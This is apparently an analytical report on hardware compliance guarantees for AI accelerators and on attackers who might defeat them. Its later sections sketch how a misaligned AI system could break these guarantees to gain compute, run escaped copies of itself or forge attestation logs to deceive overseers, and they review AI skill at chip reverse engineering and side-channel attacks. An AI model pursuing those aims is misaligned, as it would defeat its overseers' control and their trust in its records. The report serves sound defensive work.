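# Hardware guarantees on AI chips against AI systems that can act in the physical world

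## What is a hardware compliance guarantee, and why would an AI system want to break it?

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these operations at once. Developers of the most capable models need large numbers of accelerators working together, and very few companies can design or make them, so people who want to set rules for AI development focus on the chips. An inspector can also count chips, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

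A hardware compliance guarantee is an assurance that a chip's users follow stated rules, because the chip itself enforces the rules or supplies evidence of compliance. A rule might cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The chip might need a licence that a regulator or the manufacturer must renew to keep it working. Or it might keep a truthful log of the programs and data it has processed, which its owner cannot rewrite. These measures are easy to combine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme in which a chip receives its next licence only after auditors have seen evidence that its recent work stayed within the rules.

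Within one country, a cloud provider could report what its customers do. Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have nobody they would all trust to see their AI programmes that closely. This is why there is interest in evidence that comes from the chip.

### Preventing forbidden use and detecting it

A licence requirement prevents forbidden use, because an accelerator that lacks a valid licence does not run. A log doesn't stop the owner from breaking the rules, but it lets somebody find out later, which helps only if they respond. Some software schemes can only detect violations in this way. They rely on a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that protects the program inside it and can produce hard-to-fake evidence of which program ran. Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner can still run a different program and produce no evidence at all.

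Both jobs depend on secret keys. A chip with security features holds a secret number that it uses to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public number can check the signature. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is and what it is running. For example, Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software from the leading accelerator designer, NVIDIA, collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the device. NVIDIA's servers compare the measurements with the values an unaltered chip would give, and return a pass or a fail.

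Someone who extracted the key could sign the same statements for a chip that no longer matched them, so the hardware also needs physical protection. A secure enclosure is a barrier around the hardware that reveals tampering or reacts to it. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace that an inspector can find, such as a broken numbered seal across a server's lid. The seal doesn't keep anyone out. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt as it happens and reacts, for instance when a drill cuts a fine wire mesh under the surface of the case. It commonly erases the key, after which the chip may still do arithmetic but can no longer sign an attestation or decrypt the data stored under that key. A harsher reaction is to disable the chip permanently.

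### Provably compliant hardware

The boldest version of the idea comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The paper defines provably compliant hardware as "physical hardware whose operation is governed by a Provable Contract". A provable contract uses secure hardware to check that an action meets a formal specification before the action takes place.

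To run a program on a GPU, a developer would submit it with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification for that GPU. A small checker would go through the proof, and the program would run only if every step were valid. The computer scientist George Necula helped develop this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. Meta-contracts sit above the contracts and set how anyone may change the rules, for example by a defined vote.

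The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so finding one can be extremely hard. Checking one takes little compute. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the MetaMath proof language that takes 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, since a false proof fails the check however clever its author. This makes the proposal attractive against an AI opponent, and Tegmark and Omohundro even compare the hardware's limits to laws of physics. However, a proof about a chip's logic may not constrain somebody who can open the chip.

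A more immediate difficulty is that today's accelerators mostly run neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that programs with proofs will generally not be neural networks, and they hope AI will help turn what such networks have learned into ordinary code. Until then, the available contracts are more modest. One example would be a chip that runs only while it holds a correctly signed licence, since they list cryptographic signatures among the things a provable contract can check.

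### The flexHEG design

In a study commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, Petrie and Aarne describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), an addition to an accelerator with two main components. The guarantee processor is small and auditable, and it monitors the accelerator and checks that the rules are followed. The secure enclosure protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne keep the two components separate partly because, in some settings, different parties may need to design and make them.

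A guarantee could, for example, cap the size of a training run. Large runs are spread over many accelerators, so the guarantee processors would have to exchange their counts over encrypted and authenticated links and add them up. If the total stayed below the cap, they could sign a certificate confirming this, which the developer could show to a regulator without revealing the model. If the guarantee also covered future use, the guarantee processor would need to be able to stop the accelerator.

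The guarantee processor could base its count on the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters or power consumption, and an attacker would have to falsify whichever of these it uses to deceive it. For the more robust guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour what they call an interlock, in which data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor or through a buffer that it can read directly. The guarantee then doesn't depend on trusting the accelerator's internal workings. A modified network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, could fill this role.

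The kind of enclosure needed depends on the adversary. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who act only if they expect to stay undetected, from overt adversaries, who do not mind being detected. A tamper-evident enclosure can deter covert adversaries. Against overt ones, Petrie and Aarne call for a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys. Otherwise, an owner could make a promise about future use and later remove the guarantee system.

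The guarantees are "flexible" because a group of parties named in advance can approve new rules and checks. That makes the approval process and the guarantee processor attractive places for a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne's remedies include publishing the processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips, or buying three processors from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third. They also want the system to add little cost, and roughly guess that an acceptable increase is 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% where there is high-level political support.

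### What an AI system could gain

An adversary model lists what an attacker is assumed to know, have and be able to do. The obvious attacker on an AI chip is a chip-owner adversary, a person, company or state that holds the chip and wants to escape its rules. An AI adversary is an AI system that itself tries to defeat the guarantee. A smuggler who asks a chatbot for advice is still a human adversary. Tegmark and Omohundro consider AI adversaries. They want designs that stay safe against hostile artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, and they list self-replication and unauthorised GPU manufacturing among the things that physical security should prevent.

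The most direct gain from breaking a guarantee would be computing power. An AI system that defeated a training cap could train a stronger successor, and one that defeated a licence could keep running after its operators had withdrawn permission. The motive requires an AI system that plans ahead to reach aims its overseers do not share. Those aims need not involve chips, because more computing power helps with a wide range of goals.

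An AI system might also want to break a guarantee so that a copy of itself could run outside its data centre. The copy would still need accelerators, and if every suitable accelerator ran only authorised programs, a stolen or escaped copy could not run. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same point about human misuse, arguing that even a model anyone can download is constrained by the hardware it must run on. A batch of chips with broken guarantees would remove that constraint. Petrie and Aarne ask of a tamper-evident enclosure that tampering with a *large number* of devices should not go undetected. That standard suits the case of a state that wants to train a forbidden model in secret, but an AI system that wants one hidden copy of itself might need far fewer chips.

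The subtlest reason for an AI system to break a guarantee may be to falsify records. With a stolen signing key, it could produce valid certificates for work that never took place, or show a compliant log while the accelerator did something else. Overseers would then keep trusting a compromised chip. Petrie and Aarne require confidential storage in a flexHEG partly to prevent such forgeries.

All three gains require either a flaw in the software or some physical reach, which is an AI system's ability to get physical work done through machines, people or suppliers.

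### What exists in late 2026

The features in commercial use concern identity, configuration and location. Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Its integrity checks run daily or on demand. NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of the total, since NVIDIA's cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands.

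The software can detect violations but not prevent them. According to TechSpot, it cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour remotely. NVIDIA also opposes such controls on principle, stating in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. An expiring licence is similar to a kill switch, so the preventive proposals face opposition from the company whose help they would need most.

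NVIDIA first presented its monitoring service as opt-in and customer-installed. It later made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The November statement extends the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no starting date.

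In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could point to a prototype of part of the flexHEG design, which takes high-resolution power measurements. Other pieces exist separately. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responsive security processors with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, but an enclosure for an accelerator would have to fit a different shape and handle far more heat. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. The nearest thing to provably compliant hardware in shipped accelerators may be the small control processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs, whose security logic, Petrie and Aarne write, appears to be formally verified. That is still far from a GPU that requires a proof for every program it runs. Even a finished design would take years to replace the chips already installed.

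Engineers have also demonstrated location checks on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation chip, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check is reliable only while the signing key stays inside the chip.

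American legislators have concentrated on location too. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require, within a year, that exported data-centre AI chips carry a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits, periodic attestations by a reliable company and the location check by signal delay would all qualify.

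The exclusions in Huizenga's text matter more for an AI adversary. The act would not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, and it would not apply to chips inside the United States. It would, however, provide for later yearly assessments of how easily someone could tamper with the mechanisms, including the expected cost of tampering at scale.

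The Senate's defence bill contained the act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final package. People familiar with the talks described the changes as minimal, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the package. If the act becomes law in a form similar to Huizenga's text, exporters will have to help show where their chips are, but they will not have to limit or record what the chips compute.

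## What attacker does tamper-resistance engineering assume?

The cost of tampering with a chip depends on the attacker, and a student with a microscope would face very different costs from a state laboratory. Anyone carrying out the yearly assessments in Huizenga's text would therefore have to specify the attacker before estimating the cost. Because no enclosure survives unlimited time and money, engineers grade attackers, devices or attacks, and claim protection only up to a stated grade.

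### Grades of attacker and grades of device

In 1991, Abraham and colleagues at IBM proposed three classes of attacker, which Anderson and Kuhn quote in *Tamper Resistance* (1996). Class I attackers are clever outsiders. They are often very intelligent, but they may not know the system well, and their equipment is at best moderately sophisticated. They tend to look for an existing weakness. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often highly sophisticated instruments. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists with complementary skills.

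In this scheme, knowledge, access and money mostly rise together. That is reasonable for people, who tend to get their training, access and instruments from an employer. An attacker with a specialist's knowledge but no laboratory is harder to classify.

The American standard FIPS 140 grades the device instead. The lecture notes *CSE 227* summarise the four levels of an older version, FIPS 140-2, as no protection, an enclosure with locks, basic tamper detection, and full tamper response. The current version, FIPS 140-3, also has four levels. A buyer learns which defences a device has, but not how many weeks or dollars it would take to get past them. The rating can also miss an easier attack. In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758, a security processor that met the requirements of the highest level, by using a flaw in the software that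 IBM supplied for it. They left the enclosure intact.

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published a scale of attackers with AI in mind. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, deals with the theft of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. It sets out five operational capacity levels:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
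|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading cyber institution, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top cyber institution, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

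The levels also differ in the infrastructure and legal cover available to the attacker. But they still largely rank attackers by how many skilled people they employ, on the assumption that a more capable operation employs more.

### Scoring an attack in points

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has the most detailed method, which scores each attack by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. This score is called the attack potential. The European Union's cybersecurity agency publishes the version for smartcards, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The points below come from the February 2025 draft of version 2. The agency's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the current one.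 The industry association GlobalPlatform (2026) still listed this as its rating method in May 2026.

Evaluators score each attack in two phases and add the scores. The identification phase covers inventing the attack and showing that it works, and ends with a script that explains each step. The exploitation phase covers repeating the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this using the script.

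| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour: 0/0. Under a day: 1/3. Under a week: 2/4. Under a month: 3/6. Over a month: 5/8. Over four months: 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0/0. Proficient: 2/2. Expert: 5/4. Experts in several fields: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0/0. Restricted: 2/2. Sensitive: 4/3. Critical: 6/5. Known to only a few individuals: 9/not practical |
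| Access to samples | Under 10: 0/0. Under 30: 1/2. Under 100: 2/4. Over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | None: 0/0. Standard: 1/2. Specialised: 3/4. Bespoke: 5/6. Several bespoke kinds: 7/8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed: 0. Restricted: 2. Sensitive: 5. Critical: 9 (identification only) |

The special test samples in the last row are chips with some protections switched off, or with secrets the tester already knows. The equipment category depends mainly on purchase price. A tool costing up to €10,000 is standard, one costing up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. A top-end GPU card counts as standard.

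The expertise levels depend on the attacker's ability to adapt. A proficient attacker can follow a procedure if somebody has described the settings in detail. An expert can also implement a newly published attack, invent one, or rework an old one to bypass a new defence. Being able to operate certain instruments is enough to count as an expert, because learning to use them takes longer than reading a manual.

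A product's rating depends on the lowest-scoring attack that succeeds against it. If that attack scores 15 points or fewer, the product gets no rating. A score of 16–20 means the product resists attackers of Basic potential, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic, 25–30 Moderate, and 31 or more High.

ENISA leaves attacks it calls "not practical" out of the calculation, and a product rates High against them. An attack that would take three to five years is usually not practical, because a generation of smartcards reaches the end of its life in that time. An attack that uses up too many samples is not practical either. If the manufacturer makes *n* copies of a product, the limit for identification is the lower of 2,000 samples and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), and the limit for exploitation is the lower of 500 samples and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). For a run of 20,000 chips, the limits are 1,025 and 248. For a product made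 in the hundreds of thousands, the fixed caps of 2,000 and 500 apply.

These limits are realistic for a criminal who has to buy or steal bank cards, but not for an AI company or a state that already owns tens of thousands of accelerators. For such an owner, an attack that ruins 2,000 chips before it succeeds would be expensive but could still be practical.

The evaluation is a modest effort by the standards of a state. ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch to take about three person-months, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. Evaluators may extrapolate to a longer attack, but only if measurements or analysis justify it. A high rating therefore reflects what a small expert team found, or could reasonably project, within a few months.

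### A published attack, scored

In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (January 2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security firm IOActive reported reading secret data out of the RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller. Raspberry Pi, which makes the chip, had invited the public to attack it. The RP2350 keeps the key to its encrypted firmware in antifuses, tiny elements that a high voltage switches permanently from 0 to 1. Synopsys, which designed this memory, had claimed that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack.

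Zonenberg and colleagues read the memory with a focused ion beam, an instrument that scans a surface with charged atoms. They estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips, then one to two days for each target. In a companion paper, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), they report that working out the memory's layout took only two test chips and about three days in the laboratory.

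These figures are enough to work out a score from ENISA's table, although an official laboratory might judge some factors differently.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 4 | One to two weeks, then one to two days per chip |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | ENISA counts operating a focused ion beam as expert work |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | Anyone can buy the chip without signing a confidentiality agreement |
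| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten chips |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 | The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars |
| Special test samples | 0 | – | Any buyer can program ordinary chips with known data |
| **Total** | **13** | **14** | **27 points: Moderate** |

If no attack on the RP2350 scored lower than this one, the chip would count as resistant to attackers of moderate potential, four points short of High. The rating depends on the equipment grade. ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider the bespoke grade for an instrument that attackers can rent, and Zonenberg and colleagues found a university laboratory that charges $200 an hour for one. Regrading the instrument as specialised would lower the total to 23, which is Enhanced-Basic.

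Expertise and equipment account for 20 of the 27 points. The same laboratory supplies both, because it hires out staff to run the instrument. The nine points for expertise are the most open to question if the attacker is an AI system.

The score does not reflect one limitation of the attack. The attack reads two neighbouring rows of memory merged into one, so it recovers a whole key only if the row next to the key is blank. Zonenberg and colleagues expect blank neighbouring rows to be common in real products, and in other cases the merged reading still narrows the search for the key.

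An AI accelerator would also be harder to attack than a 40-nanometre microcontroller. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that features on the most advanced chips are smaller than the resolution of most common ion-beam editing tools. His point is about altering circuits, so it does not settle whether an attacker could read a stored key. Zonenberg and colleagues think the physics behind their method applies to antifuse memories across many manufacturers and chip generations.

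### Four attackers on a flexHEG

A score for one chip doesn't account for the attacker's purpose, or for the number of chips and the need for secrecy that follow from it. Petrie and Aarne specify all three in four scenarios for their flexHEG design.

| Scenario | Who holds the chips | Staff | Secrecy | Chips to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company evades domestic rules | The company, in its own data centres or through a cloud provider | A few trusted employees | Covert | A small number, unless the tampering is hard to detect |
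| A state cheats on a treaty | The state | Possibly hundreds | Covert | No figure given, but a large secret project would need many |
| A state openly breaks a treaty | The state | Possibly thousands | Overt | Thousands or millions to escape licensing |
| Outsiders steal model weights | The victim | No figure given; may include a rogue employee | Not stated, but thieves would usually want to avoid notice | Possibly one |

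The company's own employees are the most likely to expose it, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to involve few people and to prefer methods it could explain away, such as an unreported flaw in the firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip). If inspectors make random visits, the company might tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. It could also leave the chips alone and exploit a loosely written rule, or secretly link two clusters of accelerators that are supposed to be separate.

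A state cheating on a treaty has more people and better tools. It may also have planted a weakness in the flexHEG if it helped to design or make it. Petrie and Aarne's example is an enclosure deliberately made vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. They concede that protecting against such weaknesses with confidence may be very difficult.

A state that breaks the treaty openly can put thousands of experts to work on the design, and any flaw they find in the guarantee's logic might let the state unlock its whole fleet of accelerators. A flaw in the physical protection would take longer to exploit, because someone would have to modify each chip individually. How many chips the state could modify depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes.

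The thief in the fourth scenario attacks somebody else's chips. RAND's levels were designed for this case, and they include the staffing figures that Petrie and Aarne leave out, ranging from one amateur to 1,000 professionals. The defender has little room for error, because a single compromised device could expose the weights.

### When is a guarantee secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne consider a flexHEG secure enough if circumventing it would not be worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances". They do not require it to stop all four attackers with certainty, which no design could do. Smartcard engineers work to a similar standard. In *Attacking smartcards*, Poll asks whether the attacker's effort is greater than the possible gain, and he treats a professional attack as a business case.

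The standard can be written as an inequality. Suppose that an attacker wants to defeat the guarantee on *N* chips, and that success would be worth *V*. Developing the attack costs *F* once, and carrying it out costs *c* per chip. Discovery has probability *p* and would cost the attacker *L*. The guarantee is secure enough against this attacker if

*F* + *cN* + *pL* > *V*.

*F* and *c* correspond roughly to identification and exploitation in the Common Criteria. The last term is not in ENISA's table. It matters a great deal to a company that could lose its licence to operate, but does little to restrain a state that has already announced it is leaving a treaty.

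The size of *N* can determine whether an attack is practical. At one to two days per chip, repeating the RP2350 attack on 10,000 chips would take 10,000 to 20,000 working days, or about 100 to 200 days for a hundred teams with an instrument each. The attack also destroys each chip, so the attacker could extract the keys but not unlock the chips. But if all the chips shared one key, the attacker would need to open only one of them. This is why Zonenberg and colleagues recommend giving each device its own key, or using cryptography that stores no long-lived secret on the chip.

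The main attacker Petrie assumes for his proposed off-switch is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. For exactly 10,000 chips, that budget would allow $100,000 per chip. His more ambitious assumption is a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly. The design is meant to raise *c* by placing thousands of separate licence checks on each chip. The attacker would have to disable most of these checks without damaging the circuits around them.

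Estimates of this kind can go out of date quickly. Before the RP2350 attack, one known way to read such antifuses was to cut out and image them a few at a time, at about $3,000 per specimen. Zonenberg and colleagues calculate that reading a 256-bit key this way would have cost more than half a million dollars. Their method needs about a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument. The cost of the cheapest known attack is only an upper limit on what an attacker has to pay, and it tends to fall. Poll warns that ten-year-old smartcards may be easy to break, and a data centre full of accelerators would cost far more to replace than a smartcard.

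Petrie and Aarne defend the standard by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say verified compliance imperfectly but made cheating harder through surprise inspections. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. "Most actors" is also a weak promise if a single violation could be catastrophic. The standard is better suited to a rule that can tolerate a few breaches, such as a limit on a country's total computing power, than to protecting one dangerous model.

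### Assumptions behind the standard

The inequality is only as reliable as its estimates, which rest on four assumptions about human attackers. The development cost, *F*, is high partly because experts are scarce. ENISA writes that only a few dedicated, experienced people operate bespoke equipment, and that the skill is hard to obtain even where a university laboratory makes the instrument available. It adds that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market for such tools. The 2011 talk *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* also lists expensive equipment, knowledgeable attackers and time as requirements for attacks that open up the chip. If expert knowledge became easy to obtain, there would be more possible attackers, though they would still need the instrument and somebody to prepare the samples.

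The cost per chip, *c*, stays high only while each chip needs separate work by hand. Physical tampering usually requires such work, but an attacker who has found a software flaw can use it on many machines at almost no extra cost. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that a flexHEG should be secure against attacks that leave the hardware intact, but only resistant to invasive ones.

How much an attacker fears discovery depends on how many chips they have tampered with and how many the inspectors examine. Suppose a company owns 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine 100 of them at random and always detect tampering. If the company has altered 100 chips, the inspectors have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only one, the chance is 1%, so inspections do little to deter an attacker who needs only one chip.

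ENISA makes a similar assumption when it assigns points for inside knowledge. It reasons that the most closely held design data is so bulky, and so dependent on the developer's own tools, that an attacker collecting it would probably be detected, even with an insider's help. The risk of detection, however, deters only an attacker who has something to lose.

The last assumption is that insiders will reveal what they know. Petrie and Aarne rely on it when they limit the company to a few trusted employees, and they list rewards for whistleblowers as a safeguard. Their own example shows that staff can keep quiet for a long time. Dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in changes that let the company's cars cheat in emissions tests, and outside testing first raised suspicions. A larger conspiracy should be easier to expose, but how much easier depends on how many of its members understand what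 they are working on.

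## What changes when the attacker is an AI system?

Chips are harder for humans to attack because expertise is scarce, manual work is slow, attackers risk discovery, and insiders may talk. How much of this protection remains against an AI system depends first on who holds the chips.

### Three relationships to the chip's owner

A chip owner can use AI as skilled labour. A company that already holds 10,000 accelerators might ask a model to study the guarantee processor, look for flaws in its firmware and plan the laboratory work. The company is still a chip-owner adversary, with lawful possession of the chips, premises it controls and money for instruments. AI lowers its development cost, *F*, and may also make the scheme easier to hide, because five trusted employees with capable models could cover fields in which none of them trained, without bringing in anyone else.

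An AI system can also act against the chips' owner, as when a developer wants the guarantee to hold but a model running on its accelerators tries to defeat it. The model doesn't lawfully possess anything, so the locks, cameras and staff that would shield a dishonest company now protect the guarantee. The model is most like a thief attacking somebody else's chips, except that it already runs on them. It can look for software flaws from the inside, but any other attack requires physical access.

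Finally, an AI system might in effect direct the company or state that owns the chips, for example because managers routinely approve its recommendations. Through the owner, it would have lawful possession of the chips, a purchasing department, perhaps a laboratory, and staff who open servers when they receive a work order. The staff could help break the guarantee without intending to or knowing that anything was wrong, so there might be no conspiracy for a whistleblower to expose.

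An owner directed by an AI system looks much like any other dishonest owner to an outside inspector, and an enclosure that can withstand a hostile state should withstand both. But a guarantee that depends on the owner's guards helps only if the AI system is acting against the owner.

### How skilled are AI systems at attacking hardware?

The most detailed evidence concerns reverse engineering. Chip designers write readable code, which software turns into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the connections between them) and then into a layout, the geometric pattern that a factory prints. Names and structure disappear along the way. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can work backwards. Of its 148 runs with two agents, GPT-6.1-sol and DeepSeek-flash, 101 were valid.

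In one task, the agent had to expose eight planted defects in a design of 2,072 standard cells, the small blocks engineers use to build logic. GPT-6.1-sol passed three of five valid runs when it started from the netlist, and two of four when it started from a layout without names. Starting from the layout raised the median time only from 25 to 37 minutes, because the agent wrote its own tool to recover the netlist. In a separate demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small circuit of about 1,900 gates that performs one step of neural-network arithmetic. In under ten minutes, it produced code that matched the original in every one of more than 250,000 simulated cycles.

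Zhou and colleagues also rearranged the netlist without changing its function, to make it harder to read. This had no measurable effect on the agents, although there were too few runs to detect anything but a large effect. Passing did not always mean that the agent had understood the circuit. After the task was reworded, the share of GPT-6.1-sol's actions that analysed the netlist's structure fell from 33% to 2%, but its pass rate barely changed. Most failures came from incomplete work. On the defect task, 26 of the 29 failed runs missed at least one hidden faulty variant. Missing one would be a serious weakness in an auditor, who has to find every defect, but less of a problem for an attacker, who may need only one.

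The provider's safety filter stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on these tasks. It let other runs with identical instructions through, so it would delay a persistent owner but not stop one. DeepSeek-flash had no refusals.

These designs are tiny compared with a data-centre accelerator, which has billions of transistors, but reverse engineering is easy to split into smaller jobs. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that cuts a netlist into pieces and gives them to agents working in parallel on a small, cheap model. A formal tool then either proves that each rewritten piece is equivalent to the original or returns a counterexample, so it catches the agents' mistakes automatically.

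Some evidence on side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from signs such as a device's power use or timing, comes from real equipment. In *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, Waligóra (2025) had GPT-4 write and run code on physical hardware, then collect and analyse the measurements. GPT-4 worked only semi-autonomously, and Waligóra aimed to show what a non-expert could do with its help.

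*SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that gives a language model 155 expert documents and a set of analysis tools. From one instruction in ordinary language, the system had to run a standard test of whether a device leaks information, using 13 sets of real measurements from smartcards, microcontrollers and reconfigurable chips. It succeeded 88–95% of the time, depending on the model, and took 253 seconds on average, while a plain agent never succeeded. Much of the expertise therefore seems to have come from the documents and tools, which somebody had to assemble once but others can copy. However, the measurements already existed, and detecting a leak is easier than extracting a key. *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on circuits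 with masking, a defence that splits secret values into random parts. It is a preprint, and other laboratories would need to repeat the work before it counted as strong evidence.

An AI system acting against the owner would have more use for leaks that a program can observe from inside the machine. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used language models to propose such leaks on iPhones and automatic checks to discard those that did not work. The system found 39 previously unreported measurements that an app can take without asking the user for permission. Without using any leaks reported in earlier studies, it could tell which of 100 apps was on the screen with 95% accuracy. The study did not cover power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or direct access to the processor's internal state, so the result may not carry over to accelerators, but it suggests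 that closing the known leaks is not enough.

Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example by briefly changing its supply voltage, to cause a mistake useful to the attacker. Finding the right disturbance takes many attempts, which a machine can make without a language model. In *GlitchLab* (2026), an automated search tested on three units of the same device found a fault of the desired kind in every campaign, while the reference settings failed on the password check. *Glitching Edge AI*, a session announcement from the test-equipment maker Keysight, describes language-model agents that tune such faults overnight on a commercial neural processor. A vendor's announcement is weak evidence, but the *GlitchLab* results make the claim plausible. The equipment is also cheap, and ENISA classes a workstation for electrical glitches as standard equipment.

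No published evaluation appears to test an AI system on the whole task of extracting a key from a sealed server. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that extract secrets, defeat protections or target commercial chips. Texas A&M University's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) invited teams to build agents that attack chip designs in design tools and simulators, before the chips are manufactured. There seem to be no results for tamper-responsive enclosures, work with a focused ion beam, or the security processors inside current accelerators.

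Tegmark and Omohundro treat the abilities of today's AI systems as a lower bound on those of a future adversary. This is reasonable for analysis but less helpful for assessing physical attacks, because in these tests a person had usually supplied the file or connected the device.

### Human and AI attackers compared

The table compares a well-funded human team with an AI system. Where the three cases differ, it says so.

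| Factor | Human team | AI system | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Scarce, and slow to train | Broad and cheap to copy, but mostly untested at the laboratory bench | AI for analysis, humans for handling instruments |
| Time | Months to develop a difficult attack | Minutes or hours for some analysis; sample preparation and imaging take as long as before | AI, until the work becomes physical |
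| Parallel work | Limited by recruitment | Limited by computing power; each physical task still needs a machine or a person | AI in software |
| Knowledge of the design | Documents, insiders, reverse engineering | The same sources, with much faster reading | AI, if somebody supplies the data |
| Access to samples | An owner has thousands; others can often buy or steal some | The owner's chips if it assists or directs the owner; otherwise only software access | Humans, unless the AI system has the owner's cooperation |
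| Equipment | Can buy, rent or borrow it | Needs money and usually a person to act for it | Humans |
| Secrecy | Private conversations and premises, but members may talk | Copies need not gossip, but operators can record what they do, and human helpers may talk | Depends on monitoring |
| Response to punishment | Fines, prison and sanctions can deter | Only losses that affect its aims can deter | Defenders have more ways to deter humans |
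| Dependence on the chips | Usually financial | May be running on the chips it attacks | Humans |

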